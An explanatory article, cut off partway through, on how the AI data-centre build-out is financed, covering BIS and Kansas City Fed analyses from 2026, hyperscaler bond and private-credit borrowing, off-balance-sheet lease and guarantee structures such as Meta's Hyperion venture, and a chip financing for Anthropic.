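# Credit risks of the AI build-out: the October 2026 analyses by the BIS and the Kansas City Fed

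## How is the AI build-out paid for?

The AI build-out is the construction of data centres, with their chips and power supply, for training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models. For years the companies behind it paid mostly from their earnings. Their cash no longer covers the spending, so they now borrow a growing share from bond investors, banks and private funds. If AI earns less than these companies hope, lenders could lose money as well as shareholders. In October 2026 two institutions published analyses of this risk: the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank in Basel that serves central banks, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, one of the twelve regional banks of the US central bank.

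### What the money buys

Computers account for most of the cost of an AI data centre. Their chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), sit in tall cabinets called racks. A current AI rack can draw well over 100 kilowatts, compared with the 5 to 10 that a rack of ordinary servers often drew, and operators increasingly pipe liquid to the chips to cool them. Many existing data centres could not run such machines without extensive refitting, which is one reason so much of the spending goes into new sites.

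In *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that a typical training campus drawing 200 megawatts, about what 170,000 average US households use, costs roughly $8.2 billion. Computing equipment accounts for $5.6 billion of that, the building for $2.2 billion and extra power infrastructure for $0.4 billion. In *Financing the AI boom*, BIS economists Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) use a rule of thumb that equipment makes up three quarters of the total. By either estimate, most of the money goes into equipment that becomes outdated much faster than a building does.

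The largest buyers are the hyperscalers, the biggest cloud companies: Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. They used to own and run most of their data centres. Now they also rent them on long leases from developers, infrastructure funds and property trusts, which pay for the buildings. Neoclouds, which are younger and usually more indebted companies, also buy chips and rent out computing power.

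The AI labs that train the models are at the end of the chain. In a March 2026 draft of the same paper, Van Nieuwerburgh noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating and could not support large-scale infrastructure borrowing on their own. They get much of their computing through contracts with hyperscalers instead. A lender to a data centre can therefore rely on a hyperscaler's promise to pay the rent, even when the demand for computing comes from a lab that the lender would not have lent to directly.

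### Cash, shares and debt

A company can pay for a data centre from operating cash flow, by selling new shares or by borrowing. Operating cash flow is the cash that its ordinary business brings in before it invests. Using this cash creates no new obligations, and the company can spend it quickly. Fortune's *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (2025) reports that tech giants used their own cash because they wanted to move first.

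Selling stock raises money that a company never has to repay, but it leaves each existing owner with a smaller share of future profits. Aldasoro and colleagues think it is a poor fit for data centres at present. AI stock prices are volatile, companies can sell new stock on decent terms only for short periods, and giving up ownership is an expensive way to fund a project that pays off over many years.

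A company that borrows keeps the ownership and spreads the cost over the life of the asset, but it owes a fixed sum whatever happens. Lenders get at most their money back with interest, however well things go, so they care mainly about the bad outcomes. The owners' own stake (the equity) protects lenders by absorbing losses first, and its size varies a lot. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, describes a $29 billion data centre expansion by Meta funded with $26 billion of debt and $3 billion of equity, about a tenth of the total. When Elon Musk's company xAI arranged to buy $20 billion of Nvidia chips, equity supplied $7.5 billion, more than a third.

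Bonds, one of several forms of debt, have been the hyperscalers' main source of outside money, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). A bond is a loan divided into pieces that investors can sell to one another. The company promises to pay interest on set dates and repay the full sum on a final date. When a bond falls due, large companies usually replace it with a new one. This exposes them to refinancing risk, the danger that investors will by then refuse to lend or want a much higher interest rate.

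Borrower and lender negotiate a private loan directly, and the lender normally holds it to maturity because the loan is not traded. When the lender is a fund or another non-bank, the loan counts as private credit. Most such funds lock in their investors' money for roughly four to eight years, and they can tailor loan terms to risks such as construction delays or a lack of power. According to Aldasoro and colleagues, this is why private credit suits large AI projects that banks and bond buyers would not usually accept.

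Borrowers that look safer pay less interest. Rating agencies such as Moody's grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay, and a grade in the upper range, called "investment grade", means the agency considers default unlikely. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, all five hyperscalers had investment-grade ratings in March 2026. Investors' own judgment of the risk is reflected in the credit spread, the extra interest a borrower pays over a safe government bond of the same length. If a ten-year government bond pays 4% and a company's ten-year bond pays 5%, the spread is one percentage point.

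An extra percentage point of interest can add billions of dollars to the cost of a large project. Meta financed Hyperion, a $30 billion data centre, mostly through outside investors. *AI's never-before-seen capital grab* (Brown, 2026) reports Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that the interest rate on the debt is at least one percentage point higher than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds, which adds more than $5 billion over the life of the deal. Meta accepted the extra cost as part of an arrangement that uses a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that owns the asset and borrows against it.

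Private loans cost even more. In the BIS data, the average private credit loan to an AI company has an interest rate 6.2 percentage points above a short-term benchmark, compared with 6.1 for other borrowers. Aldasoro and colleagues find this puzzling because lenders treat AI companies as ordinary risks while share prices imply extraordinary profits. They conclude that either lenders underestimate the risk or shareholders overestimate the earnings. But lenders and shareholders could also both be right. Lenders do not share in the upside, so a company with a small chance of enormous profits and an average chance of default should have a high share price and pay an average interest rate.

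### When spending caught up with cash flow

The industry spent about $500 billion to $600 billion on data centres for AI between 2023 and early 2026, according to estimates that the Dallas Fed, another of the US central bank's regional banks, gathered in February 2026. The hyperscalers appear to have paid for a significant part of this from their own funds. According to the same estimates, the industry will spend a further $3 trillion to $5 trillion over three to five years.

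The five hyperscalers together spent about $97 billion on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips (capital expenditure) in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's paper. The paper projects that they will spend over $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time.

Other tallies for 2026 differ, partly because they cover different companies. In June the Carnegie Endowment estimated that big US technology companies would spend about $670 billion, or about 2% of US GDP. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put 2025 spending at $380 billion and cite forecasts of roughly double that for 2026. In August *Follow the Money*, by the investor Catalyst, added up the companies' own guidance to $775 billion, a little below Van Nieuwerburgh's figure and up from $431 billion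 in 2025. Morgan Stanley estimated about $800 billion for 2026 and $1.1 trillion for 2027, according to FXStreet's *The AI boom is starting to look like a credit bubble* (2026). Whether spending exceeds cash flow in 2026 or only matches it, almost nothing remains for dividends, share buybacks or a reserve.

The hyperscalers borrowed to fill the gap, issuing an average of $28 billion of debt a year from 2021 to 2024 and $121 billion in 2025, according to Investment Executive's *The AI buildout has entered its debt era*. Wells counts nearly $90 billion of bonds from Oracle, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon in the last quarter of 2025, so most of that year's borrowing seems to have come in its final three months. Morgan Stanley expects outside capital to supply more than half of the $2.9 trillion that the hyperscalers' extra computing needs will cost through 2028. No single debt market is deep enough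 to supply that much, and Scott Wilcoxen, who runs digital infrastructure investment banking at JPMorgan Chase, told Fortune that it will take all of the main funding channels.

Van Nieuwerburgh told reporters in September that recent interest rate rises would not deter much development because the builders were too keen. If that is right, the cutback in borrowing has to come from others who compete for the same savings, including governments and home buyers.

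### Builders borrow, chipmakers do not

In November 2026, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis published a study of ten large technology companies: the five hyperscalers plus Apple, Broadcom, IBM, Intel and Nvidia. They compared data centre builders with chipmakers. EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026) gives the main results.

From late 2024 to mid-2026 the builders' operating cash flow averaged $197.5 billion a quarter and their investment $196.4 billion. Net borrowing (new debt minus repayments) averaged $30.2 billion a quarter, up from $3.2 billion in an earlier comparison period that EconoTimes dates to 2012–2018. Of the roughly $228 billion a quarter from cash flow and borrowing, the builders invested $196 billion, paid shareholders about $27 billion, and added some $4 billion to reserves. They could just about have covered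 their investment without new debt if they had paid shareholders nothing. They cut payouts from 27.1% of cash flow to 13.6%, but chose to borrow rather than stop them. That is a more comfortable position than that of a company that must borrow to finish a building. However, these are averages over a period of steeply rising spending, and the builders presumably had less slack by the end.

The chipmakers' accounts differ from the builders'. The chipmakers took in $41.0 billion a quarter and invested $22.7 billion, paid off slightly more debt than they took on, and raised payouts to shareholders to 34.4% of cash flow. This is to be expected because equipment makes up most of a data centre's cost, and the builders' spending is the chipmakers' revenue. If orders stopped in a downturn, a chipmaker would lose sales and its share price would fall, but it would have comparatively little debt to default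 on, while the builders and their lenders would be left with the data centres.

Investment of $196 billion a quarter comes to $785 billion a year, far more than the hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2025. The economists probably include research and development, which a companion post, the St. Louis Fed's *Hyperscalers’ Cash and Investment during the AI Boom* (2026), also covers. Reassuringly, the ten companies' combined debt fell from nearly 30% of their assets in 2023 to roughly 25% in early 2026, while other listed US companies stayed near 34%. But that ratio combines chipmakers that hold a lot of cash with companies that are borrowing to build. It fell because assets grew faster than debt, so its reliability depends on whether those assets, many of them chips, are worth their recorded value. The economists also left out future lease and purchase obligations, which make up a good part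 of the new commitments.

### How large could it become?

Van Nieuwerburgh's September paper projects $10.3 trillion of US investment from 2025 to 2032. The estimate is based on a list of data centre projects, planned and under way, and an assumption about how many of them developers will finish. According to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026), the paper projects that 182.8 gigawatts of new capacity will open by 2032, another 117.2 will open later and 226.9 will never open. A campus costs about $41 billion per gigawatt, so the sites that open by 2032 account for roughly $7.5 trillion. Developers spend the rest by the end of 2032 on sites that open later.

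Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft calculated the total by simply multiplying 200 gigawatts by the campus cost. His October revision, issued through the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US network of economists, lowered that total by more than a trillion dollars.

| Draft | US capacity completed by 2032 | Investment | Average share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 200 GW | $8.2 trillion | 2.8% |
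| September 2026 | 183 GW | $10.3 trillion | 3.6% |
| October 2026 | 188 GW | nearly $9 trillion | 3.2% |

On any of these figures, the build-out would be larger as a share of GDP than the major American investment booms of the past. The September paper puts railway investment at 2.24% of GDP a year from 1870 to 1890 and telecoms investment at 1.10% from 1996 to 2003. The March draft put electrification at 1.1% from 1905 to 1925 and the interstate highways at 1.6% from 1956 to 1973.

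The comparison with railways is less reliable than it looks. Van Nieuwerburgh has said that the historical figures were not all calculated on the same basis, and that the railway figure may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. This omission is large because the AI figure includes chips, the closest equivalent to rolling stock in a data centre. Counting only buildings and power, which make up about a third of the cost, would reduce the September AI figure to about 1.2% of GDP, well below the railway figure.

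Spending so far is also much smaller than the projected average of 3% of GDP a year. Aldasoro and colleagues put US investment in data centres and chip factories at about 1% of GDP in mid-2025, similar to the shale oil boom of the 2010s and half the rise in technology investment during the dot-com years. In January 2026 they expected data centre spending alone to reach 0.8–1.3% of GDP within five years. The companies have raised their plans since then, but spending 3% a year would still be a much larger undertaking.

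In *The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast* (2026), the economist Shane Greenstein doubts that the projected build-out will happen. He points out that the projection shows what follows from certain assumptions without estimating how likely they are. A forecast would have to allow for prices, bottlenecks, politics and competitors' reactions, and a build-out on this scale would mean a massive redirection of labour and materials. Greenstein considers half of the October figure plausible, which would still be about 1.6% of GDP a year, as much as the interstate highways.

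Much depends on how many announced projects are built. According to FXStreet's *148 gigawatts announced, 12 running* (2026), the industry has announced 148 gigawatts of hyperscale capacity since the start of 2024, of which 12.3 were running by September 2026 and 20.6 were under construction. Some of that gap exists because large sites take years to finish. But the September scenario needs an average of nearly 23 gigawatts to open every year from 2025 to 2032, and it already assumes that developers will abandon more than two fifths of the pipeline. FXStreet also argues that lenders are advancing money against announced capacity as though it were certain to be built, when the wait for electrical transformers alone may determine whether it is.

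## What did the BIS and the Kansas City Fed publish in October 2026?

The two October papers cover different aspects of the same construction boom. *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026) examines how companies borrow for AI infrastructure and how trouble could spread from that borrowing. The Kansas City Fed's *Beyond Valuations* discusses financial risks that go beyond overpriced shares and may last much longer. Both are short research papers, not official warnings, and they don't commit either institution to any action.

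### Whose views these are

The BIS belongs to 63 central banks. It manages part of their reserves, hosts the committees that write international banking standards, and employs economists who study threats to financial stability. It does not supervise any bank, so it cannot make a private lender disclose or refuse a loan.

The BIS published *Building AI on credit* on 27 October as BIS Bulletin No. 140. The paper's web page credits Egemen Eren, but Bulletin pages sometimes list only one of several authors, so there may be others. BIS Bulletins are short, fairly technical papers on current topics, written mostly by BIS staff. Each carries a notice that the views are the authors' and not necessarily those of the BIS.

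Aldasoro and colleagues thanked the BIS's general manager, Pablo Hernández de Cos, for his comments in their January paper on AI financing (Bulletin 120). Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Bulletin 137). These acknowledgements don't mean he endorsed the papers, but they suggest that he was following the research, and presumably he would have objected to a thesis he thought badly wrong.

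The Kansas City Fed supervises banks in a seven-state region in the middle of the United States, and its president takes part in the meetings that set US interest rates. Its Economic Bulletins are short articles by the bank's researchers on current questions. Like research from the other regional Fed banks, they represent their authors' views, not Federal Reserve policy. The bank's president, Jeff Schmid, has separately asked whether AI is becoming "too big to fail", according to The Next Web's *A Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming ‘too big to fail’*.

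### Borrowing now, and change that lasts

Eren argues that spending on AI infrastructure is growing fast and that companies finance a rising share of it with long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements. The debt appears in a company's accounts as ordinary borrowing. The off-balance-sheet arrangements, such as a long lease on a data centre that a separate company owns, create obligations that work like debt but do not appear in the accounts as debt.

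Most of the bonds that hyperscalers sold in 2025 run for more than five years, the BIS noted in March. This secures funding for projects that take years to build and spares the companies frequent refinancing, but it also exposes lenders for longer, and the chips may be outdated before the bonds fall due. Off-balance-sheet arrangements make it hard for outsiders to add up what a company owes. Eren's bulletin is subtitled "structures and spillovers", and the two are linked because working out who would suffer if payments stopped requires knowing who owes what to whom.

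The Kansas City Fed's bulletin begins with the spread of AI investment across industries, financial institutions and markets, which has made investors exuberant and raised concerns about a "disorderly repricing", in which many investors sell at once and prices drop suddenly. The bulletin argues that the financial risks extend beyond short-term distortions in valuations and may bring significant long-term structural shifts. Share prices can fall and recover within a few years, but a structural shift is a lasting change in how an economy or its financial system works, and it may not reverse when prices settle.

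Another 2026 paper from the same bank, *Is the AI Boom Volatility-Biased Technological Change?*, suggests what such a shift could be. According to the paper, the boom is concentrated in the most volatile sectors of the US economy and could keep volatility high. If those sectors grow as a share of the economy, output could swing more widely for years, whether or not investors had priced AI shares correctly.

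The two questions can have different answers. If AI share prices halved but the hyperscalers kept paying their rent and interest, shareholders would lose a great deal and lenders very little, so few losses would spread in the way that concerns Eren. An economy that had reorganised itself around AI investment would still face the consequences. If AI instead earned everything its backers hope for, lenders would get their money back, but the financial system could still end up depending much more on a few technology companies than before. The Kansas City question therefore matters even if AI is profitable, while the BIS question matters mainly if some borrower cannot meet its payments.

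Neither abstract calls the build-out a bubble, predicts a crash, takes a position on whether AI will earn enough to cover its debts, or gives a figure for possible losses. The Kansas City Fed hedges its main claim with "may", and Eren's abstract describes a trend without rating how dangerous it is. The BIS gave a plainly worded verdict in what it published earlier in the year.

### January: "appear moderate"

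In January, Aldasoro and colleagues wrote that the AI boom's risks to the economy and financial stability "appear moderate" and that the boom could last only if AI companies met high earnings expectations.

They seem to have based this mainly on the size of the boom and how little most lenders had at stake. Using US construction and national accounts data, they compared the AI boom with six earlier investment booms. Japan's commercial property boom in the 1980s and Australia's mining boom two decades later were each more than five times as large relative to GDP. In a commercial database of private loans, only about a fifth of private credit funds had lent to AI-related companies, and such loans made up about 5% of the average fund's lending. The AI-related category was broader than data centres and included "big data" and cloud technology companies.

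Both grounds for reassurance are weaker than they look. The size of a boom is a poor guide to how much growth slows afterward. Economic growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average after the earlier booms, and it slowed most after the dot-com boom, which was small relative to GDP. If the 5% is an average over all funds, the fifth of funds that lend to AI must have about a quarter of their loans there.

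Aldasoro and colleagues raised the possibility of "systemic spillovers", losses that spread through the financial system. They cited the opacity of private credit and the spread of circular financing, in which a supplier funds a customer that then commits to buy from it. They also warned that some new financing structures might hide debt by moving it off the balance sheet, and thought the damage could exceed what earlier booms suggest if a large fall in the stock market accompanied the end of the boom.

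The six-page BIS bulletin rated the overall risk "moderate" and contained no earlier, lower estimate for comparison. Central Banking's *Private credit to play bigger role in AI boom* therefore overstated the findings when it reported that BIS researchers believed the boom might pose more risk "than previously thought", mainly because of hidden debt.

### March: "shadow borrowing"

In March, the BIS's *Quarterly Review* carried a short box on how hyperscalers borrow. Bloomberg Government's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026) attributes the box to Eren, Ingomar Krohn and Karamfil Todorov. They used the term "shadow borrowing" for obligations that are "economically akin to debt but largely reside outside corporate balance sheets".

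Part of their evidence came from bond sales and from credit default swaps, contracts that insure a lender against a borrower's default. This insurance had become more expensive, especially on the debt of hyperscalers with lower credit ratings. They attributed the increase to the amount of new debt and to doubts about whether the projects would pay off, so the higher price reflects more than fear of default.

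Eren and colleagues concluded that the arrangements tie hyperscalers more closely to private credit funds and insurers and, because banks also provide funding, are "potentially creating new shock transmission channels". They did not give the risk an overall rating, such as "moderate". The October thesis is very close to theirs, and both mention the "rising share" of spending that companies pay for with borrowed money.

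### June: "similarly disruptive"

The BIS's annual economic report, published on 28 June, contained the strongest language. It has a different standing from the bulletins, and readers can fairly take it as the view of the BIS. In *Strengthening foundations for the future*, the speech presenting the report, Hernández de Cos (2026) called it the bank's flagship publication, "where we set out our perspectives".

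The first chapter, the BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), names the sustainability of AI investment as one of four pressure points in the world economy, alongside persistent inflation, growing financial vulnerabilities and weakening public finances. War in Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz in March and driven up oil prices, and investors had begun to expect central banks to raise interest rates.

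The BIS economists make the comparison with 2008 when they discuss a sudden reassessment of risk by investors. A sharp fall in share prices could make lenders more wary of companies in general and lead them to tighten credit. The economists note that stock and credit markets rarely fall sharply at the same time, but that they did in the Great Financial Crisis of 2007–09 and in the "dash for cash" of March 2020, when investors at the start of the pandemic sold almost anything they could. They write that a repricing of risk this time "has the potential to be similarly disruptive" because it could freeze corporate credit and so reduce investment across the economy. Either an AI bust or higher interest rates could trigger it.

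The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026) left out much of this. It said a bust could be as bad for credit as 2008 but omitted the comparison with 2020. That matters because the two episodes were very different. Central banks calmed the violent market panic of March 2020 within weeks, whereas the crisis of 2007–09 brought down large banks and held back lending for years. A disruption "similar" to both could fall anywhere between them. The headline also presented AI as the only trigger, although a rise in interest rates would be enough.

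The BIS economists based their concern on a model as well as an analogy. In the model, AI companies compete for a market that only a few will dominate. Each has a reason to invest more than would be good for the group, so as spending rises, the surplus left for the whole sector after investment and interest shrinks. The surplus can turn negative in the model's bad scenario, where AI turns out half as productive as hoped and some of the companies' financial partners pull out.

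The June chapter also compares the AI boom with earlier ones. In January, Aldasoro and colleagues had measured booms relative to GDP and found this one unremarkable. The June chapter instead measures how fast investment grew from its low point before each boom. It finds that the AI boom resembles the American canal boom of the 1830s, the British railway boom of the 1840s, the 1920s boom and the dot-com boom in scale and pace. All four earlier booms ended in recession.

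This comparison probably overstates the case for alarm. The AI line shows only the hyperscalers' capital expenditure, while the 1920s line shows all private fixed investment in the United States. Spending by a few companies can triple in a few years without being large relative to the economy, but total investment almost never grows that fast. Part of the difference between January's "not particularly large by historical standards" and June's worrying parallels is therefore due to the two groups of economists measuring different things.

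### Did the judgement change?

Most of the reasons for concern in June already existed in January: hidden debt, opaque private lending, circular deals and profits that had yet to appear. The two verdicts do not strictly contradict each other, because Aldasoro and colleagues rated the risks as a whole, while the annual report describes how bad things could get. A risk can be moderate overall because it is unlikely, yet still do enormous harm if it happens. Neither publication gives a probability for an AI bust, so it is unclear whether the BIS came to think one more likely.

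But its account of the bad case became more severe. In January the feared outcome was a sharp correction in shares and debt that might affect growth more than usual. In June it was a corporate credit freeze like those in two of the worst market panics in living memory. This was partly because the hyperscalers' commitments had run further ahead of their cash, the cost of insuring some AI companies' debt had risen, and the war had added a second possible trigger, higher interest rates. The speaker had also changed, since it was three economists writing in their own names who had called the risks moderate, which the BIS as an institution had never done.

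The BIS's press release for the report, *Global economic pressure points call for policy discipline*, was milder than the passage on credit. In it, the BIS described AI financing as "increasingly leveraged" (more dependent on debt) and mentioned complex interactions within the AI supply chain.

On 14 July the BIS published Bulletin 128, *AI disruption in private credit* (2026), on a related risk, that AI will take business away from software companies that have borrowed heavily. It looks at business development companies, American investment funds that lend mostly to smaller firms. These funds had about $115 billion in loans to software companies, about a fifth of all their lending. The loans had not yet suffered, and the bulletin concludes that low leverage and secured lending "may limit spillovers". It also notes that lenders had recently accepted lower credit spreads, which leaves them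 less income to absorb losses. The same day, PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust* (2026) reported on another BIS publication, which found that excessive AI investment could make the boom unsustainable.

The September *Quarterly Review* was calmer in tone. In *Financing the digital economy*, Doerr (2026) wrote that private credit had helped pay for the shift to a digital economy since 2020, through loans against companies' cash flows and intangible assets such as software. Doerr also co-wrote the January bulletin with two others.

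On 1 October Frost and colleagues published an analysis of the circular deals that the annual report had singled out as a weakness. They found that 46.4% by value of AI companies' investments in other AI companies between 2021 and 2025 were between companies that also had a supplier relationship. They saw sensible reasons for this, since a company that depends on scarce chips wants to secure its supply, and a supplier may know more about a young customer's prospects than an outside investor does. But they concluded that the deals still carry risks for the wider economy and make the sector less transparent. Eren's bulletin followed less than four weeks later, and its abstract uses neither the word "moderate" from January nor "disruptive" from June.

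## How do companies borrow without the debt appearing on their balance sheets?

Hyperscalers keep data centre debt off their balance sheets by renting from separate companies that own the buildings and borrow the money. According to Universal Asset Owners' *BIS paper says off-balance-sheet AI debt concentrates risk on a few hyperscalers*, Eren describes how these companies use a hyperscaler's lease to issue debt with a credit rating. A new company with a half-finished building and no revenue gets a good rating only because a tenant like Meta has promised to pay the rent. The risk is concentrated because only a few tenants have credit good enough to support these companies, however many there are and whoever owns them.

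### The common structure

The BIS described the usual arrangement in its March box on hyperscaler borrowing. Investors known as sponsors put equity into a special-purpose vehicle or a joint venture, and the hyperscaler typically takes a minority stake. The vehicle then borrows through a private placement, selling notes (in effect, bonds) directly to private credit funds and other large investors rather than to the public. It uses this money to buy or build the data centre.

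Lenders want to know who will pay them back, so the hyperscaler commits itself in advance. It may sign a long operating lease, a rental contract under which the owner keeps the building, or a capacity offtake agreement, under which it buys or reserves a set amount of computing capacity or electricity for years ahead. It may also provide guarantees. Once the data centre opens, the hyperscaler pays rent to the vehicle, the vehicle pays interest and principal to the noteholders, and the owners keep whatever remains.

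Banks support the vehicles with funding lines, which are standing agreements to lend up to a set limit. A bank can therefore have money at stake in a data centre even if private funds hold all the notes.

Under this arrangement, the hyperscaler pays rent for many years instead of a large sum upfront. Its capital expenditure looks lower during construction, and its operating costs are higher afterwards.

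### What the accounting rules require

A hyperscaler must consolidate the vehicle if it controls it, which means adding the vehicle's assets and debts to its own balance sheet. Control usually means holding a majority of the votes, but votes matter little in a vehicle whose contracts settle almost everything in advance. US standard-setters therefore introduced a separate test in 2003, after the energy company Enron kept large debts in vehicles it did not consolidate.

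The test applies to "variable interest entities", a category that includes most thinly funded, single-purpose vehicles. A company must consolidate such an entity if it has the power to direct the activities that matter most to the entity's economic performance and could take a significant share of the entity's losses or gains. A tenant that guarantees the value of the building meets the second condition, so whether it must consolidate the entity depends on whether it also has that power.

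Even without consolidation, a tenant that is a listed US company has had to show a liability since 2019 for nearly every lease longer than a year, equal to the present value of the rent it has committed to pay. Companies don't usually count this liability as debt if the lease is an operating lease. But the liability appears only when the owner hands over the building, which may be years after the tenant signed. The tenant includes rent for a renewal period only if it is reasonably certain to renew. It also includes only the amount it will probably have to pay under a residual value guarantee, which is a promise to make up the difference if the building is later worth less than an agreed sum.

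A company that expects to use a data centre for twenty years can therefore sign a four-year lease with options to extend, and record only four years of rent. Lenders would not normally finance a building that lasts for decades on a four-year lease, but they do so here because the guarantee pays out if the tenant leaves and the building has lost its value. A cap on the guarantee limits what the tenant can owe, and the lenders and owners bear any loss above it.

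Off-balance-sheet commitments can be larger than a company's recorded debt. In its accounts for the first quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) listed $58.75 billion of bonds on the balance sheet and, in a note, about $182.88 billion of leases that had not yet begun. The leases start between 2026 and 2036 and run for up to 30 years, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. A dollar of rent due in 2050 is much less of a burden than a dollar of debt due soon. S&P Global Ratings counted about $675 billion of such leases across the hyperscalers, according to Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*.

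Purchase commitments also stay off the balance sheet until the supplier delivers. Meta had another $237.67 billion of these, mostly for cloud capacity from other companies and for servers, data centres and other hardware. It had also agreed to buy up to $14.72 billion of cloud capacity over five years, less whatever the provider sells to other customers. This works much like a guarantee, since Meta pays the most when no other customers buy the capacity.

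### An invented example

Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion. A vehicle raises $9 billion by selling notes and $1 billion in equity, with $800 million of the equity coming from an investment fund and $200 million from the future tenant. The tenant signs a four-year lease at $800 million a year, with options to extend it to twenty years, and guarantees that the site will be worth at least $7 billion if the tenant leaves.

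On day one, the tenant's balance sheet includes its $200 million stake and none of the $9 billion of debt. The tenant does not consolidate because its accountants judge that the most important decisions are whether to find new tenants or sell the site, and the fund controls those. It records no lease liability because the lease has not begun, and nothing for the guarantee because it thinks it is unlikely ever to pay out. If it had built the same site with its own bonds, it would have recorded the full $9 billion.

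When the site opens, the tenant records a lease liability. At a discount rate of 5%, four years of rent are worth about $2.8 billion today, while twenty years would be worth about $10 billion, the cost of the whole site.

Over the four years, the rent covers the interest, at a little over 6%, and reduces the debt to $8 billion. Demand for AI then disappoints, the tenant leaves, and the site sells for $4 billion. The tenant had guaranteed $7 billion, so it pays the $3 billion difference, and the lenders lose $1 billion. The equity is wiped out, including the fund's $800 million. In total the tenant loses $3.2 billion, though it had only $200 million on its balance sheet at the start.

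The outcome depends on the sale price, and on whether the tenant can still pay:

| Site sells for | Guarantee pays | Lenders receive (of $8bn) | Lenders lose | Owners receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9bn | nothing | $8bn | nothing | $1bn |
| $7.5bn | nothing | $7.5bn | $0.5bn | nothing |
| $4bn | $3bn | $7bn | $1bn | nothing |
| $1bn | $6bn | $7bn | $1bn | nothing |
| $4bn, tenant bankrupt | nothing | $4bn | $4bn | nothing |

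If the site's price falls below $7 billion, the tenant bears all of any further loss. The lenders then have much more reason to care about whether the tenant stays solvent than about how much the site would fetch. This is why a rating agency can grade the notes partly on the tenant's credit, and why the tenant's position is much like a borrower's.

### Meta's Hyperion venture

In October 2025 Meta (2025) announced a joint venture with funds run by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, to build and own the Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. The Blue Owl funds took 80% and Meta kept 20%. Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings, and the funds contributed about $7 billion in cash. The venture then paid Meta about $3 billion. Total development costs are about $27 billion, and the partners committed to cover their shares of what remains. Part of Blue Owl's money came from debt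 sold privately to PIMCO, a large bond manager, and other investors.

The $27 billion pays for buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network infrastructure, but doesn't appear to cover the chips. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a two-gigawatt campus, the size of Hyperion, needs about $26 billion of buildings and power infrastructure and another $56 billion or so of computing equipment. The lenders' collateral is therefore the part of the data centre that ages slowly, and Meta has to fund the computing equipment, which costs more, some other way.

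The leases begin in 2029. According to Meta's first-quarter accounts, each has an initial term of four years, with options to renew for up to twenty years in total, and the initial commitment is about $12.31 billion. This is less than half of the campus's cost, so the first four years of rent can't repay the lenders, who depend on Meta renewing or on its guarantee. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported that the guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders.

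Meta's guarantee covers any shortfall between the value of the campus when Meta leaves and a threshold that starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. The starting threshold is higher than the $26 billion of debt, whereas in the invented example the guarantee was smaller than the debt. The guarantee lasts for the first 16 years of operation. With four-year terms, Meta can leave after years 4, 8, 12 and 16, so the guarantee covers practically all of its chances to leave, and Meta still bears the risk of a fall in the building's value if it leaves early.

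At the end of March 2026, Meta's balance sheet showed its stake in the venture at $2.37 billion, about a twentieth of the $45.99 billion that Meta gave in the notes as its maximum possible loss. That maximum consists of the stake, the $12.31 billion of rent, the $28 billion guarantee and about $3.3 billion that Meta still had to invest. It overstates any likely loss because it assumes that the campus becomes worthless while the threshold is still at its highest, and it counts rent as a loss even though Meta would have had the use of the campus.

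Meta does not consolidate the venture because it has no power to direct the activities it judged most important, which are those involved in remarketing the campus, such as negotiating with future tenants and selling individual properties. It does manage the construction, provide administrative and property management services, and rent the entire campus.

This argument is partly reasonable, because the contracts fix most of the venture's income as long as Meta stays, leaving little to decide. But it depends on Meta's departure being the most important event for the venture, while Meta records nothing for the guarantee because it considers a payment improbable. Both judgements can be right, since an unlikely event can still be the most damaging one, but both also help keep obligations off Meta's balance sheet. If AI demand were so weak that Meta no longer wanted a two-gigawatt campus built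 for its own use, other buyers probably wouldn't pay close to full price for it.

Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young, listed the decision in its report on the 2025 accounts as a matter that required especially difficult judgement. Auditors of large US companies have to list such matters, and most of their reports contain at least one. The listing shows that the decision was difficult, but doesn't imply that it was wrong. Wallstreetcn's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated!* (2026) therefore overstates its significance by calling it a "rare warning".

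Meta used the same structure again in July 2026, when it announced a venture with the investment firm BlackRock for a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas (Meta, 2026). BlackRock's funds own 80% of the venture. The initial leases last four years, and Meta's guarantee covers the first 16 years. The campus costs about $14 billion, and the guarantee starts at about $13 billion, again slightly more than the debt of $12.5 billion.

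### Anthropic's chips

The largest deal of 2026 to follow a similar pattern financed chips instead of buildings, for an AI lab instead of a hyperscaler. In June, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone led a financing of about $35 billion for computing equipment that Anthropic will use. According to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Represents Apollo in US$35 Billion Capital Solution for Broadcom AI XPV* (2026), the financing will help Anthropic add more than one gigawatt of capacity. The vehicle draws the money over several years, so it did not owe the full sum at the start.

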